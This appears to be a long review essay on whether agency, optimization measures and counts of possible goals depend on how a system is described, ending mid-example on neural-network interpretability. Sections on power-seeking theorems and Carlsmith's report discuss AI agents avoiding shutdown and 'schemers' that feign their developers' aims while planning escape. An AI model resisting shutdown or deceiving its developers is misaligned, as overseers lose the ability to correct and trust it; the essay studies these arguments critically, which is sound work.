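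This example is a variation on one of Jiang's. A robot goes through one of two doors and then sees a light, which is green with probability 0.9 behind the left door and 0.6 behind the right, and otherwise red. The robot has a green button and a red button, and gets a reward of 1 for pressing the one that matches the light. Its camera records colour, but a filter turns the picture grey before it reaches the program that chooses the robot's actions.

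| | Filter counted as part of the agent | Filter counted as part of the environment |
|---|---|---|
| What crosses the boundary | A colour picture | A grey picture |
| Optimal policy | Either door, then the matching button | Left door, then the green button |
| Return of the optimal policy | 1 | 0.9 |
| Return of "left door, then green" | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The optimal policy is the best rule for choosing actions based on the inputs that cross the boundary, so it depends on where the boundary is. The expected return of a fixed policy is invariant when the boundary moves. We can estimate it by running the robot many times and averaging its rewards, without deciding where the agent begins.

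The difference matters if the robot learns by imitation. An expert that sees colour has no reason to prefer the left door. If the expert happens to use the right door, a robot that copies that choice can expect at most 0.6.

Guarantees about a learning program can also depend on the boundary. In another of Jiang's examples, two situations are equally likely, and the only action earns 1 in one and 0 in the other. The program predicts 0.5 in both. If the boundary separates the situations, each prediction is wrong by 0.5, and a standard theorem guarantees only that the expected reward is at least −0.5, although no reward is below 0. If the boundary merges them, the prediction is right and the theorem guarantees at least 0.5. Jiang proves a different guarantee that depends only on the program's predictions and on averages over the data, so it is the same for every boundary.

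Abel and colleagues cite Jiang's Proposition 10 as evidence of boundary-dependence, but the proposition is about whether data can confirm a common assumption in learning theory. Jiang's examples support their point better.

### Finding agents by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock may be just the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't grow if we widened the pipe, so it isn't an agent.

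In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three and chooses to go left or right. The squares are icy, so it moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. We then change the probability that the cheese is on the left to 0.9 and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. The mouse passes the test if it switches to going left.

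The same method can distinguish ends from means, which we often can't do by observing behaviour in a fixed environment. Suppose we make the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. But this result depends on which variables the model includes. If we leave out the cheese, the model contains no further effects of position that we could remove, so the method identifies the mouse's position as its goal.

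Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right agents and goals under certain assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change. The procedure also requires a model with extra "mechanism variables", such as the slipperiness of the ice and the mouse's decision rule. MacDermott and colleagues object that the procedure finds an agent in the model with these variables but not in the model without them, although the two are essentially the same causal model.

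The thermostat example provides the two frames required for Abel and colleagues' argument. If we replace a room's heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat won't adapt, so it isn't an agent by this test. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the process of training a reinforcement learning system as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, which no longer changes. A language model that changed its behaviour when its prompt described a change in its tools would pass the test without retraining.

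### The comparison with velocity

A quantity can depend on a frame and still be real. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train travelling at 30, her velocity is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Observers on the train and on the platform don't disagree, because each can get the other's figure by adding or subtracting 30. They also agree on how fast she is approaching the door at the end of the carriage. Physicists kept relative velocity when they gave up velocity relative to absolute space.

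Abel and colleagues have no comparable rule for agency. They say they don't rigorously define a frame or formally prove their claim, and that it is unclear how to choose a frame. Knowing that a thermostat and its designers together form an agent doesn't tell us whether the thermostat alone is one, so we have to do another experiment to find out.

The four choices are also less alike than the word "frame" suggests. When we move the boundary, we describe a different system, so it isn't surprising that a thermostat alone lacks some properties of a thermostat together with its designers. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their argument doesn't depend on the boundary alone. But choosing which changes count as adaptation is like choosing how tall someone must be to count as tall. It changes who counts as tall without changing anyone's height. Whatever we mean by "adaptive",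 the thermostat's output changes with the temperature and its rule doesn't.

The argument therefore shows that "this system is an agent" is incomplete, just like "this train is moving at 30 metres per second". It doesn't show that the complete statement is a matter of opinion, because specifying the system, the variables and the test settles whether the thermostat adapts.

### Cartesian frames

The Cartesian frames framework has rules for moving the boundary. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) represents a situation as a matrix with a row for each of the agent's options and a column for each possible state of the environment. Each cell contains the outcome, called a possible world.

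Suppose Ann and Ben can each push a heavy door, which opens only if both push. We can describe this with a matrix whose rows are the agent's options and whose columns are the environment's states. If we treat Ann and Ben as a team, the matrix has four rows and one column. If we treat Ann alone as the agent, it has two rows, and Ben's choice provides two columns. Garrabrant and colleagues call moving Ben's choice from the rows to the columns externalising, and moving it back internalising. Both matrices contain the same four outcomes.

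An agent controls an event if it has one option that makes the event certain and another that rules it out. The team controls whether the door opens. Ann doesn't, because she can keep it shut but can't make sure that it opens. Control depends on whether we draw the boundary around Ann or the team. We can calculate it for either boundary from the same information, much as we can calculate a velocity relative to either the train or the ground.

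A matrix can also contain duplicates. The next example combines two of Garrabrant's. Someone can ask for chocolate or not, while thinking of either green or red. Oranges or apples are available, and there may be chocolate too. Anyone who asks for chocolate gets it if there is any, and gets fruit otherwise:

| | Oranges | Apples | Oranges and chocolate | Apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
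| Ask, thinking of green | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| Ask, thinking of red | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| Don't ask, thinking of green | orange | apple | orange | apple |
| Don't ask, thinking of red | orange | apple | orange | apple |

The top two rows are identical, and so are the bottom two, so we can keep one of each. The columns all differ. But suppose we record only how much the person enjoys the snack, with 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate. The columns for oranges and apples are then identical, and so are the two columns with chocolate, which leaves a much smaller matrix:

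| | Fruit only | Fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 2 | 3 |
| Don't ask | 2 | 2 |

Removing duplicate rows and columns is called biextensional collapse, and two matrices are biextensionally equivalent if they collapse to the same matrix, apart from the labels. In the resulting quotient, each row stands for a set of options that always have the same results. The collapse preserves which of the recorded outcomes the agent can bring about or prevent.

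The quotient doesn't record how many ways there are to do the same thing, which matters if we want to assign probabilities to the rows. Suppose the person could also think of blue, but only while asking. Someone who picked a row at random would then ask three times out of five with the original matrix, but half the time with the collapsed one. To avoid this, we would have to give each merged row the combined probability of the rows it replaced.

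The quotient also loses the person's thoughts, but only because the outcomes didn't include them. If we record "chocolate, while thinking of green" and "chocolate, while thinking of red" as different worlds, the rows are no longer duplicates. What the collapse removes therefore depends on the intended interpretation. *Biextensional Equivalence*, a post in the series where Garrabrant first presented the framework, recommends the collapse as a way to be less realist about possible agents and environments and to care only about differences between worlds. It doesn't privilege any division into agent and environment.

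These rules deal with only one of Abel and colleagues' four choices. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* explains that the framework assumes the agent is free to choose, and describes what the agent could do rather than what it does. We could write a matrix for a falling stone by listing the ways it might land as its "options", and the matrix would still be mathematically valid.

### Markov blankets

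Another way to draw the boundary uses Markov blankets, a statistical idea that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 to help with reasoning about probabilities. A Markov blanket for some variables is a set of other variables that separates them from everything else. Once we know the state of the blanket, nothing outside it tells us any more about what is inside. For example, if a neighbour has promised to phone when she hears your burglar alarm, and you know the alarm is ringing, learning that a burglar set it off doesn't make her call any more likely.

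Supporters of the free energy principle, the theory behind active inference, also use Markov blankets to mark the boundaries of living things. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) argue that this confuses a statistical tool with a supposed physical boundary. They call the tool a Pearl blanket and the boundary a Friston blanket, after the neuroscientist Karl Friston. A Pearl blanket is part of the model, like a contour line on a map, whereas a Friston blanket is supposed to be part of the world, like a river.

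Friston's best-known evidence is a 2013 simulation of particles in a fluid. He selected the eight most densely connected particles as the inside of a system and calculated their Markov blanket, which surrounded them like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that he counted only electrochemical influences as connections, although the particles also exerted mechanical forces on each other. They add that a different threshold for a connection would have changed the result. They also find this arrangement unsurprising, because the particles were close together and affected mainly their neighbours.

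Their own example is the knee-jerk reflex. Certain neurons in the spine fire if a doctor's hammer strikes the knee or if the patient's brain sends a command to move the leg. Suppose the strike and the command are independent, each with probability 0.1. If the neurons fire, the probability that the brain sent a command is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. If we then learn that the hammer struck, the probability falls back to 0.1. Learning about the hammer changes the probability of a command even when we know that the neurons fired, so the hammer belongs to the command's Markov blanket. Yet nobody would say that the hammer is part of the patient's boundary.

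We can get the hammer out of the blanket by adding detail to the model. The hammer stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine. If we include this signal, it replaces the hammer in the blanket. The boundary has then moved because we added a variable, even though nothing about the patient has changed. In a commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues, Marco Facchin adds that using the method to find systems is circular, since we have to choose the variables inside a system before we can calculate their blanket.

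In *The empire strikes back*, Ramstead (2021) replies in defence of the free energy principle. He argues that Pearl and Friston blankets are the same mathematical object in different settings, just as 1 is the same number among the whole numbers, where nothing lies between it and 2, and among the real numbers, where infinitely many numbers do. He also denies that the theory is metaphysics. On his instrumentalist view, all scientific models are literally false but can be useful, and a blanket is part of a scientist's model of a boundary. We can test that model against rivals by how well each accounts for the data.

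The point about mathematics doesn't answer the main objection, which concerns what the object represents. The instrumentalist reply does, but it means the mathematics can't settle where an organism or a mind really ends. Bruineberg and colleagues had already accepted that an instrumentalist could use blankets safely, but thought the result less interesting for that reason. Evidence can still favour one boundary over another for a given purpose. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, take a middle position. They agree that using the tool to justify claims about real boundaries is dangerous, but see a continuity between the two interpretations. *The inner screen model of consciousness* (2023) still uses the stronger language, describing systems as "endowed with a boundary, called a Markov blanket".

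A system with a clear physical boundary may still lack a statistical one. Supporters of the principle have often assumed that a blanket exists when the inside and outside of a system have no direct connection. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) examines this assumption in two standard models of systems that, like living things, are not in equilibrium. Memory is one source of difficulty, because an event at the boundary may leave traces both inside and outside, and those traces can still be correlated when the boundary no longer shows any sign of the event.

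### Agents inside the world

These models treat the agent as acting on the world from outside, wherever we draw the boundary. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes what goes wrong when the agent is part of the world it is trying to model and change.

A matrix assumes that every row can go with every column. Suppose the environment contains an exact copy of the agent, which always makes the same choice. If both can be nice or nasty, the matrix has four cells, but the outcomes in the two cells where they choose differently can never happen. These cells are surplus of the impossible kind. But if we delete them, the agent's options no longer have a result in every state of the environment, so we can't use the matrix to say what the agent would gain by acting differently while its copy stayed the same.

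An embedded agent also has to fit its model of the world inside the world. A robot with ten bits of memory has 1,024 memory states. A world that contains this robot and a single light switch has at least 2,048 states, so the robot can't have a different memory for each. It has to leave things out, so it faces the same choice of variables as an observer deciding whether the robot is an agent. The commentary *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) argues that a thinker also needs to represent its own boundary to work out what its actions will cause, and that this puts the Markov blanket "in the eye of the beholder".

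Finally, the agent consists of parts that the world can alter. If water gets into the robot's circuits, its program may change, and the option it chose may no longer describe what it does. Cartesian frames can represent some such cases. In one of Garrabrant's examples, a person can choose whether to carry an umbrella, but in one possible state of the environment a meteor hits the earth before the person is born. The column for the meteor contains the same outcome in every row, so the person can guarantee neither carrying an umbrella nor lacking the choice to carry one. Under the formal definition, a person who might never have existed controls nothing unless we first assume that there is no meteor.

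## Do measures of optimization and counts of possible goals depend on the description?

Most measures of optimization and counts of possible goals depend on how finely we describe the possibilities. If we split one outcome into several, we change how many outcomes are worse than the one a system achieved. If we split one state into several, we change how many goals favour reaching it. Probabilities avoid this problem, because splitting a possibility only divides its probability among the parts. But the probabilities need a source, and much of the debate about these methods is about what that source should be.

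### Bits of optimization

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures how well a process has done by how unlikely chance would be to do as well. He ranks the possible outcomes by the preferences of the agent or process, and then calculates

optimization power = log₂(number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the one achieved).

Suppose a robot can put a parcel on any of eight shelves and prefers higher ones. The top shelf gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits of optimization, the second shelf gives 2, and the bottom shelf gives 0. Only the order of the outcomes matters, so changing the zero or unit of the robot's utility function doesn't change these values.

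The number of outcomes does have an effect. Suppose we describe one of the shelves in eight ways that nothing in the world distinguishes:

| Description | Outcomes counted | At least as good as the top shelf | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label for each shelf | 8 | 1 | 3 bits |
| Eight labels for the top shelf | 15 | 8 | log₂(15/8) ≈ 0.91 bits |
| Eight labels for the bottom shelf | 15 | 1 | log₂ 15 ≈ 3.91 bits |

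The parcel is on the top shelf in every row. We could merge the duplicates and get 3 bits again, but only if we already know which labels are duplicates. A parcel can also lie in more positions on a wide shelf than on a narrow one, and the robot's preferences don't determine whether to count shelves or positions.

When outcomes vary continuously, we can't count them. Suppose a machine cuts cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres, and bigger cubes are better. It produces one with sides of 1.8 centimetres. If we spread the possibilities evenly over length, 10 per cent of them are at least as good, which gives 3.3 bits of optimization. Spreading them evenly over volume instead gives 27 per cent and 1.9 bits. A measure is a rule that gives each set of outcomes a size, and counting is the simplest one. Yudkowsky accepts that the calculation needs a measure.

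### Choosing a baseline

Yudkowsky interprets the number of bits as how surprising the result would be without optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this explicit with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. If the parcel has a 1/8 chance of ending up on the top shelf by default, the probabilities of eight labels for that shelf still add up to 1/8, so the robot still gets 3 bits.

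The result now depends on the default. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room within a degree of 20°C in winter. If the room would be in that range one hour in 64 with the heater off, the thermostat scores 6 bits. If the default is instead a person switching the heater on and off at random, which keeps the room in that range a quarter of the time, the thermostat scores 2 bits. Both figures are correct relative to their defaults, just as a passenger has one velocity relative to the train and another relative to the ground.

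In a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one reader argues that finding the right default distribution is the whole problem. Getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert, so it should take less optimization there. To account for this, we have to decide how likely a taco is by default in each place, which is close to what we wanted to measure. Another reader worries that someone who understood an optimizer completely would never be surprised by what it did, so nothing would count as an optimizer. The reply is that the default distribution leaves the optimizer out, so knowing how it works shouldn't change the amount of optimization measured.

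Yudkowsky's measure also doesn't reflect how much better one outcome is than another. The second-best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* discusses a version that uses utilities. This version subtracts the worst outcome's utility from every utility, then calculates what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The share doesn't depend on the zero or unit of utility, but it depends on what the worst outcome is.

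Suppose the evening at home, the film and the concert have utilities of 0, 4 and 10 and are equally likely by default. The concert contributes 10/14 of the total, so attending it gives 0.49 bits. If we add a disaster with utility −1,000 and no chance of happening, and measure utilities from that new minimum, the concert contributes 1,010/3,014 of the total. Attending it then gives 1.58 bits, more than three times the original score.

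### Flint's optimizing systems

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) looks at how a system behaves when disturbed, instead of how improbable the result is. He defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations, called the basin of attraction, towards a small set of target configurations, despite disturbances on the way. The definition applies to an agent and its environment together, so we don't need to separate them.

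One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If we change the estimate from 1.2 to 3 while the program is running, it still ends up at about 1.414. Similarly, builders working from a blueprint will rebuild a wall that somebody knocks down overnight. By contrast, if we move one billiard ball while the others are bouncing around the table, the balls will probably come to rest in different places.

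*Defining optimization* notes that we could describe any system as aiming at exactly what it ended up doing, just as we can find a utility function for any sequence of choices. Flint's definition helps with these trivial targets because it depends on where the system would have gone from other starting points, so billiard balls ending up in an arrangement once isn't enough to make that arrangement a target.

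Convergence doesn't depend on the scale we use. If we record the cube of the program's estimate instead of the estimate itself, the numbers approach 2.83 instead of 1.414, but the same starting points lead to the same result. "Broad" and "small", however, again need a measure, and we can't leave them out. A sandcastle on a windy beach will become a heap of sand from almost any starting shape, even if disturbed along the way. We don't count the wind as optimizing because far more arrangements of sand are heaps than castles, and that comparison depends on how we count arrangements.

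Classical mechanics offers a natural measure, volume in the space of all the particles' positions and momenta. But the laws of motion preserve this volume, so an isolated system can't squeeze a large set of starting states into a smaller one. A ball settles at the bottom of a valley because friction turns its motion into heat, and different starting points leave the surrounding molecules in different states. So the system converges if we describe only the ball's position, but not if we describe every molecule. Flint's definition therefore assumes a choice of variables as well as a measure.

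Yudkowsky makes a similar point about his own measure. Forcing a switch to 1 without knowing its current setting creates some disorder elsewhere, such as waste heat. We call the result an improvement because we care about the switch and not the heat.

Some comparisons of robustness don't require a measure. Flint adds a robot to the example of the ball in the valley, whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. Gravity can bring the ball back after a push, and the robot can also lift it over a barrier. If we disturb only the ball and the valley, the system with the robot recovers from every disturbance that the ball alone recovers from, and from others too, so it is more robust however we weigh the disturbances. But if we can also damage the robot's program, neither system is necessarily more robust in every respect.

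### Utility as description length

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, 2021) treats optimization as changing the world so that it takes fewer bits to describe in a particular code. The most efficient code for a probability distribution M uses about log₂(1/M(x)) bits for state x, so likely states have short descriptions. If M comes from a model in which a finished house is more likely than a pile of timber, the house takes fewer bits to describe, so building it shortens the description.

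Any utility function over a finite set of outcomes can be turned into such a code by setting

M(x) = 2^(αu(x))/Z,

where α is any positive number and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The description of x then takes log₂ Z − αu(x) bits, so the option with the highest expected utility also has the shortest expected description. Goal probabilities in active inference are related to utilities in the same way, except that the logarithms are natural ones and the scale is fixed. For the three evenings, the descriptions have these lengths:

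| Evening | Utility | Bits if α = 1 | Bits if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home | 0 | 10.02 | 5.21 |
| Film | 4 | 6.02 | 3.21 |
| Concert | 10 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

Going to the concert instead of staying at home saves 10 bits in one code and 5 in the other, though the agent's preferences are the same in both. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that a saving in these bits is a gain in utility, so it changes whenever we rescale utility. Yudkowsky's bits therefore measure something different, since they depend only on the order of outcomes and the baseline.

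Wentworth also divides the expected description length into the entropy of the outcome, which measures how unpredictable it is, and the distance of the actual probabilities from M. With α = 1, the film for certain and a 40 per cent chance of the concert both have an expected description length of 6.02 bits. The film has an entropy of 0 and a distance of 6.02, while the gamble has an entropy of 0.97 and a distance of 5.05. The agent appears to be trading predictability against closeness to its model.

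But we can remove this difference by adding a variable, as Wentworth shows with a similar example. Suppose the biased coin that settles the gamble is tossed whatever the agent chooses, and we include the result in the description. If M treats heads and tails as equally likely, both options now take 7.02 bits, made up of an entropy of 0.97 and a distance of 6.05. So the division into two parts depends on which variables we list, even though the agent is indifferent between the options under either description.

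We can't learn anything about a particular system from the equivalence alone, because it holds for every utility function on a finite set of outcomes, including one that rewards a robot for driving in circles. Every policy therefore shortens descriptions in some code. We would learn more if the code came from another source. For example, an architect's blueprint gives us a code before the builders start, so we can check whether their work shortens the site's description in that code.

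### Counting reward functions

Some arguments about AI risk count goals instead of outcomes. The best-known of these are about instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will find the same means useful, such as staying switched on or gaining power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves theorems of this kind for Markov decision processes.

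Suppose a robot can switch itself off for good or enter a workshop, where it can stay at the bench or by the window. It maximises its long-run average reward, so it goes to whichever of the three states has the highest reward. If the rewards are 5 for off, 2 for the bench and 1 for the window, it switches itself off. If we swap the rewards for off and the bench, staying on becomes best. The same swap turns every reward function that favours off into one that favours staying on, and no two give the same result, so at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour staying on as favour off. Here, four of the six possible arrangements favour staying on.

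Turner and colleagues call the set of all such rearrangements an orbit. They show that the same argument works whenever the long-run possibilities after one action contain a relabelled copy of those after another, provided that the remaining possibilities don't overlap with either. They say that "most" reward functions favour the first action if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour it as favour the second. Agents maximising their average reward therefore tend to avoid any one state that they can never leave, such as being shut down. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive, although most of them have nothing to do with the game's score.

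Turner and Tadepalli show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that the majority grows with the number of copies. If the workshop had three places to stay, at least three quarters of each orbit would favour staying on. They suggest that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

Turner and colleagues also define a state's power, which is roughly the reward per step that an optimal agent gets when it starts there, averaged over possible reward functions. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the off state has a power of 1/2. The bench has a power of 2/3 if the robot can also move to the window, because the larger of two such rewards averages 2/3.

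The action that leads to more power isn't always optimal for most goals. In one example, the first action leads to a power of 3/4 and the second to 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions because it is a detour for the rest.

### Four ways to be off

These results depend on the list of states, though not on how large the rewards are. If the three states have independent random rewards from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so the robot stays on with probability 2/3. Suppose we instead describe off as four states, one for each colour of a standby light, and the robot can choose the colour. If each state has its own independent reward, only two of the six states are on, so the probability of staying on falls to 1/3. The power available through switching off rises from 1/2 to 4/5, the average of the largest of four rewards.

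If the colours are only labels, all four must have the same reward, and the probability goes back to 2/3. If we give them independent rewards, we are assuming that the robot might care about the colour as much as about whether it is on. We can't use the theorem to decide whether to assume this.

Thorstad (2026) bases an objection on this point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He imagines that engineers replace the off state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Accepting this result would mean that there is an easy way to make AI systems safe. One could reply that an agent would see all the dreams as much the same, but that means giving up counting states, which was the reason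 for expecting the agent to avoid being switched off.

A defender of the theorems could answer that a robot's goals are likely to concern differences between the places it can reach while active, such as what it builds there, but not differences between ways of being off. This is plausible for many tasks, but it is a claim about which differences matter to the robot, and we need evidence about its goals to support it.

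### Randomly chosen desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow puts a probability distribution directly over an agent's desires. He assumes that how much we expect the agent to like a world is the same for every possible world, that it is as likely to like a world more than expected as to like it less by the same amount, and that learning how much it likes one world gives us no information about how much it likes the others. In any one-off decision between two acts with different expected consequences, the agent is then as likely to prefer one as the other, so survival has no advantage over death in a direct choice between them.

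With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to have the highest expected utility. If our uncertainty about each world's utility follows the same normal distribution, the agent is more likely to choose acts whose results are more certain. An act's expected utility is an average over the worlds it might lead to, and averaging over more worlds makes extreme values less likely. The standard deviation of the expected utility is proportional to √(Σp²), where p is the probability of each world given the act. It is twice as large for an act with one certain result as for an act with four equally likely results.

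This bias also depends on how we divide the worlds. Suppose the colour of the standby light is random and we count each colour as a separate world. Switching off now leaves something to chance, which makes it less likely to be the best option. Letting the robot choose the colour had the opposite effect:

| Description of off | Probability that staying on is best |
|---|---|
| One state | 0.67 |
| Four states with the same reward | 0.67 |
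| Four states with independent rewards, and the robot chooses | 0.33 |
| Four equally likely states with independent rewards, and chance decides | 0.72 |

The last row assumes normally distributed rewards. The odds between any two particular plans, such as staying at the bench and switching off, are even in every row.

Gallow finds two more biases when an agent makes several decisions in sequence, one towards keeping its current desires and one towards acts that give it more choices later, as entering the workshop does. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or greater intelligence. He also points out that an agent may not pursue something that would help it achieve its aims. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money.

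One reply is that most randomly chosen goals make control over the future very valuable, so most agents would seek it early on. Gallow agrees that more plans begin with seeking power, but he says such plans often leave more to chance, and he doesn't know which effect would be stronger. He also asks critics of his method which distribution over desires they would use instead.

### Schemers and overfitting

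The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith discusses a similar argument in a report on schemers, which are AI systems that pretend to share their developers' aims while planning to escape and pursue other goals. The argument is that a schemer could have almost any ulterior goal, while a system that isn't scheming must have benign motives. There are therefore more possible schemers, so training seems more likely to produce one.

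Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject this reasoning, partly because it would also show that neural networks almost never generalise to new data. Suppose we train a network to tell cats from dogs on ten photographs and then test it on ten new ones. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to label the new photographs, all consistent with perfect performance on the first ten, and only one gets every new photograph right. If each labelling were equally likely, the network would do no better than a coin toss on the new photographs. Real networks often do much better, because training makes some labellings more likely than others.

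The count of schemers also depends on how we divide goals. Wanting paperclips and wanting staples are two possible motives for scheming, and wanting to help with tax returns and wanting to help with travel plans are two benign motives. We can subdivide either kind of motive as finely as we like.

Defenders reply that researchers had to work out how to prevent overfitting, where a network learns its examples without learning the general rule. The success of those methods doesn't show that the earlier worry was misplaced, and we may not yet have similar methods for preventing scheming. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks scheming is unlikely just because networks generalise well. But the disagreement is then about what training favours, which counting possible goals can't settle.

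### Letting training supply the measure

*counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of these arguments. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Training could provide such a reason. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their "most" weights every member of an orbit equally, although some may be more likely in practice. They add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking may still be hard to find.

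Thorstad puts more weight on training. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more arrangements that favour crime, but doesn't make him more likely to be a criminal. He argues that we likewise need to know how an AI system learns its values before we can say which rearrangements could easily have come about.

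Suppose engineers train the robot 100 times from different random starting points, and 90 of the resulting robots switch off when asked. This suggests that about 90 per cent of training runs produce a robot that switches off when asked, whether we describe off as one state or four. We have to count training runs rather than possible settings of the network's weights, since many settings can produce the same behaviour. The figure depends on the training method and the test, just as a number of bits depends on a baseline, and the robots might behave differently in a situation the engineers didn't test.

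Training can also favour the wrong goal. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It also learned to value collecting keys, and in places with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. So replacing the count with a probability from training gives us something we can measure, at least for systems we can train and test repeatedly, but it doesn't show that AI systems will be safe.

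### Conclusions that need no count

Some claims about power hold for every reward function, so we don't need to count or weigh reward functions to establish them. Suppose the workshop also has an off switch. The robot could enter the workshop, switch off there, and get the same long-run average reward as if it had switched off now. Entering the workshop therefore never lowers the best long-run average reward it can achieve, however we label the states.

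With discounting, the delay can reduce the robot's return. If the reward is 3 per step for being off and 0 for the first step in the workshop, and γ = 0.9, switching off at once returns 30 and switching off one step later returns 27. Even without discounting, the result doesn't imply that the robot will resist being switched off, because a robot that values being off most highly will eventually use the switch.

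The comparison works because one set of options contains the other, which is often not the case. An agent with more money and an agent with more knowledge can each do things the other can't, and which has more power depends on how we weigh the goals that money and knowledge serve. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, likewise concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but that the claim may have limited predictive value because we can't always rank an agent's options.

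## Can the inside of a neural network show which description is right?

Looking inside a neural network can rule out some descriptions that fit its behaviour, but it rarely leaves only one. The network's internal numbers also contain redundancies, and a flexible enough method of interpretation can find almost any algorithm in them. We have more reason to trust an interpretation if it correctly predicts what the network will do with new inputs, or after we change something inside it. By this standard, the evidence that capable agents contain models of their surroundings is stronger than the evidence that anyone has located a goal inside a network.

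### Redundant weights and activations

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. In a common design, each unit in a hidden layer multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant called a bias. It passes on the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. The number it passes on is its activation.

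The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. If we swap two units together with all their weights, the next layer adds up the same numbers in a different order. A layer of ten units therefore has 3,628,800 equivalent orders.

The size of an activation is arbitrary too. Suppose a unit multiplies an input of 5 by 2 and passes on 10, which the next layer multiplies by 3 to get 30. If we multiply the incoming weight by 10 and divide the outgoing weight by 10, the activation becomes 100 but the result is still 30. One unit can therefore seem to respond more strongly than another only because of how the weights are scaled. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) derives both symmetries for a network without biases. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the rule for networks with biases,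 where we rescale the biases along with the incoming weights.

Directions inside a network can be artifacts as well. The last layer of a typical language model represents the text so far as one list of numbers and each possible next word as another. To score a word, the model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. It then converts the scores, called logits, into probabilities. We can apply any invertible linear map to the texts and a compensating map to the words without changing a single score:

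| Description | First text | Second text | Word | Word's score after each text | Cosine similarity of the texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, 5) | 3 and 5 | 0 |
| Transformed | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (3, 2) | 3 and 5 | 0.71 |

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. Here it makes the texts look unrelated in one description and fairly similar in the other, though the model predicts the same words in both. Whether a flat boundary can separate one group of texts from another is an invariant, meaning it doesn't depend on which description is used.

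*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) gives conditions under which models of this kind that produce the same probabilities can differ only by a linear map. One condition is that the words' lists vary in enough directions. *All or None* (2024) gives an example that fails this condition, with three words at (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Changing a text's first number adds the same amount to all three scores, so the probabilities don't change, just as adding a constant to the rewards of two responses doesn't change which one people prefer. We can therefore distort the texts' first numbers with a wavy curve, which no linear map could undo, and still get the same probabilities.

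In practice, two models' outputs are at best nearly the same. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs models whose probabilities are very close but whose internal representations are very different. Close logits are a better sign of similar representations, and *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) relates the distance between two models' logits to how similar their representations are.

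### Several explanations of one small network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the algorithm a network uses and where in the network it runs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's standards lead to a single explanation. They trained tiny networks on simple logical tasks such as XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

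We can see how rival explanations arise by building a network with four hidden units. Its output is unit 1, minus twice unit 2, plus units 3 and 4, and we read any output above 0.5 as a 1:

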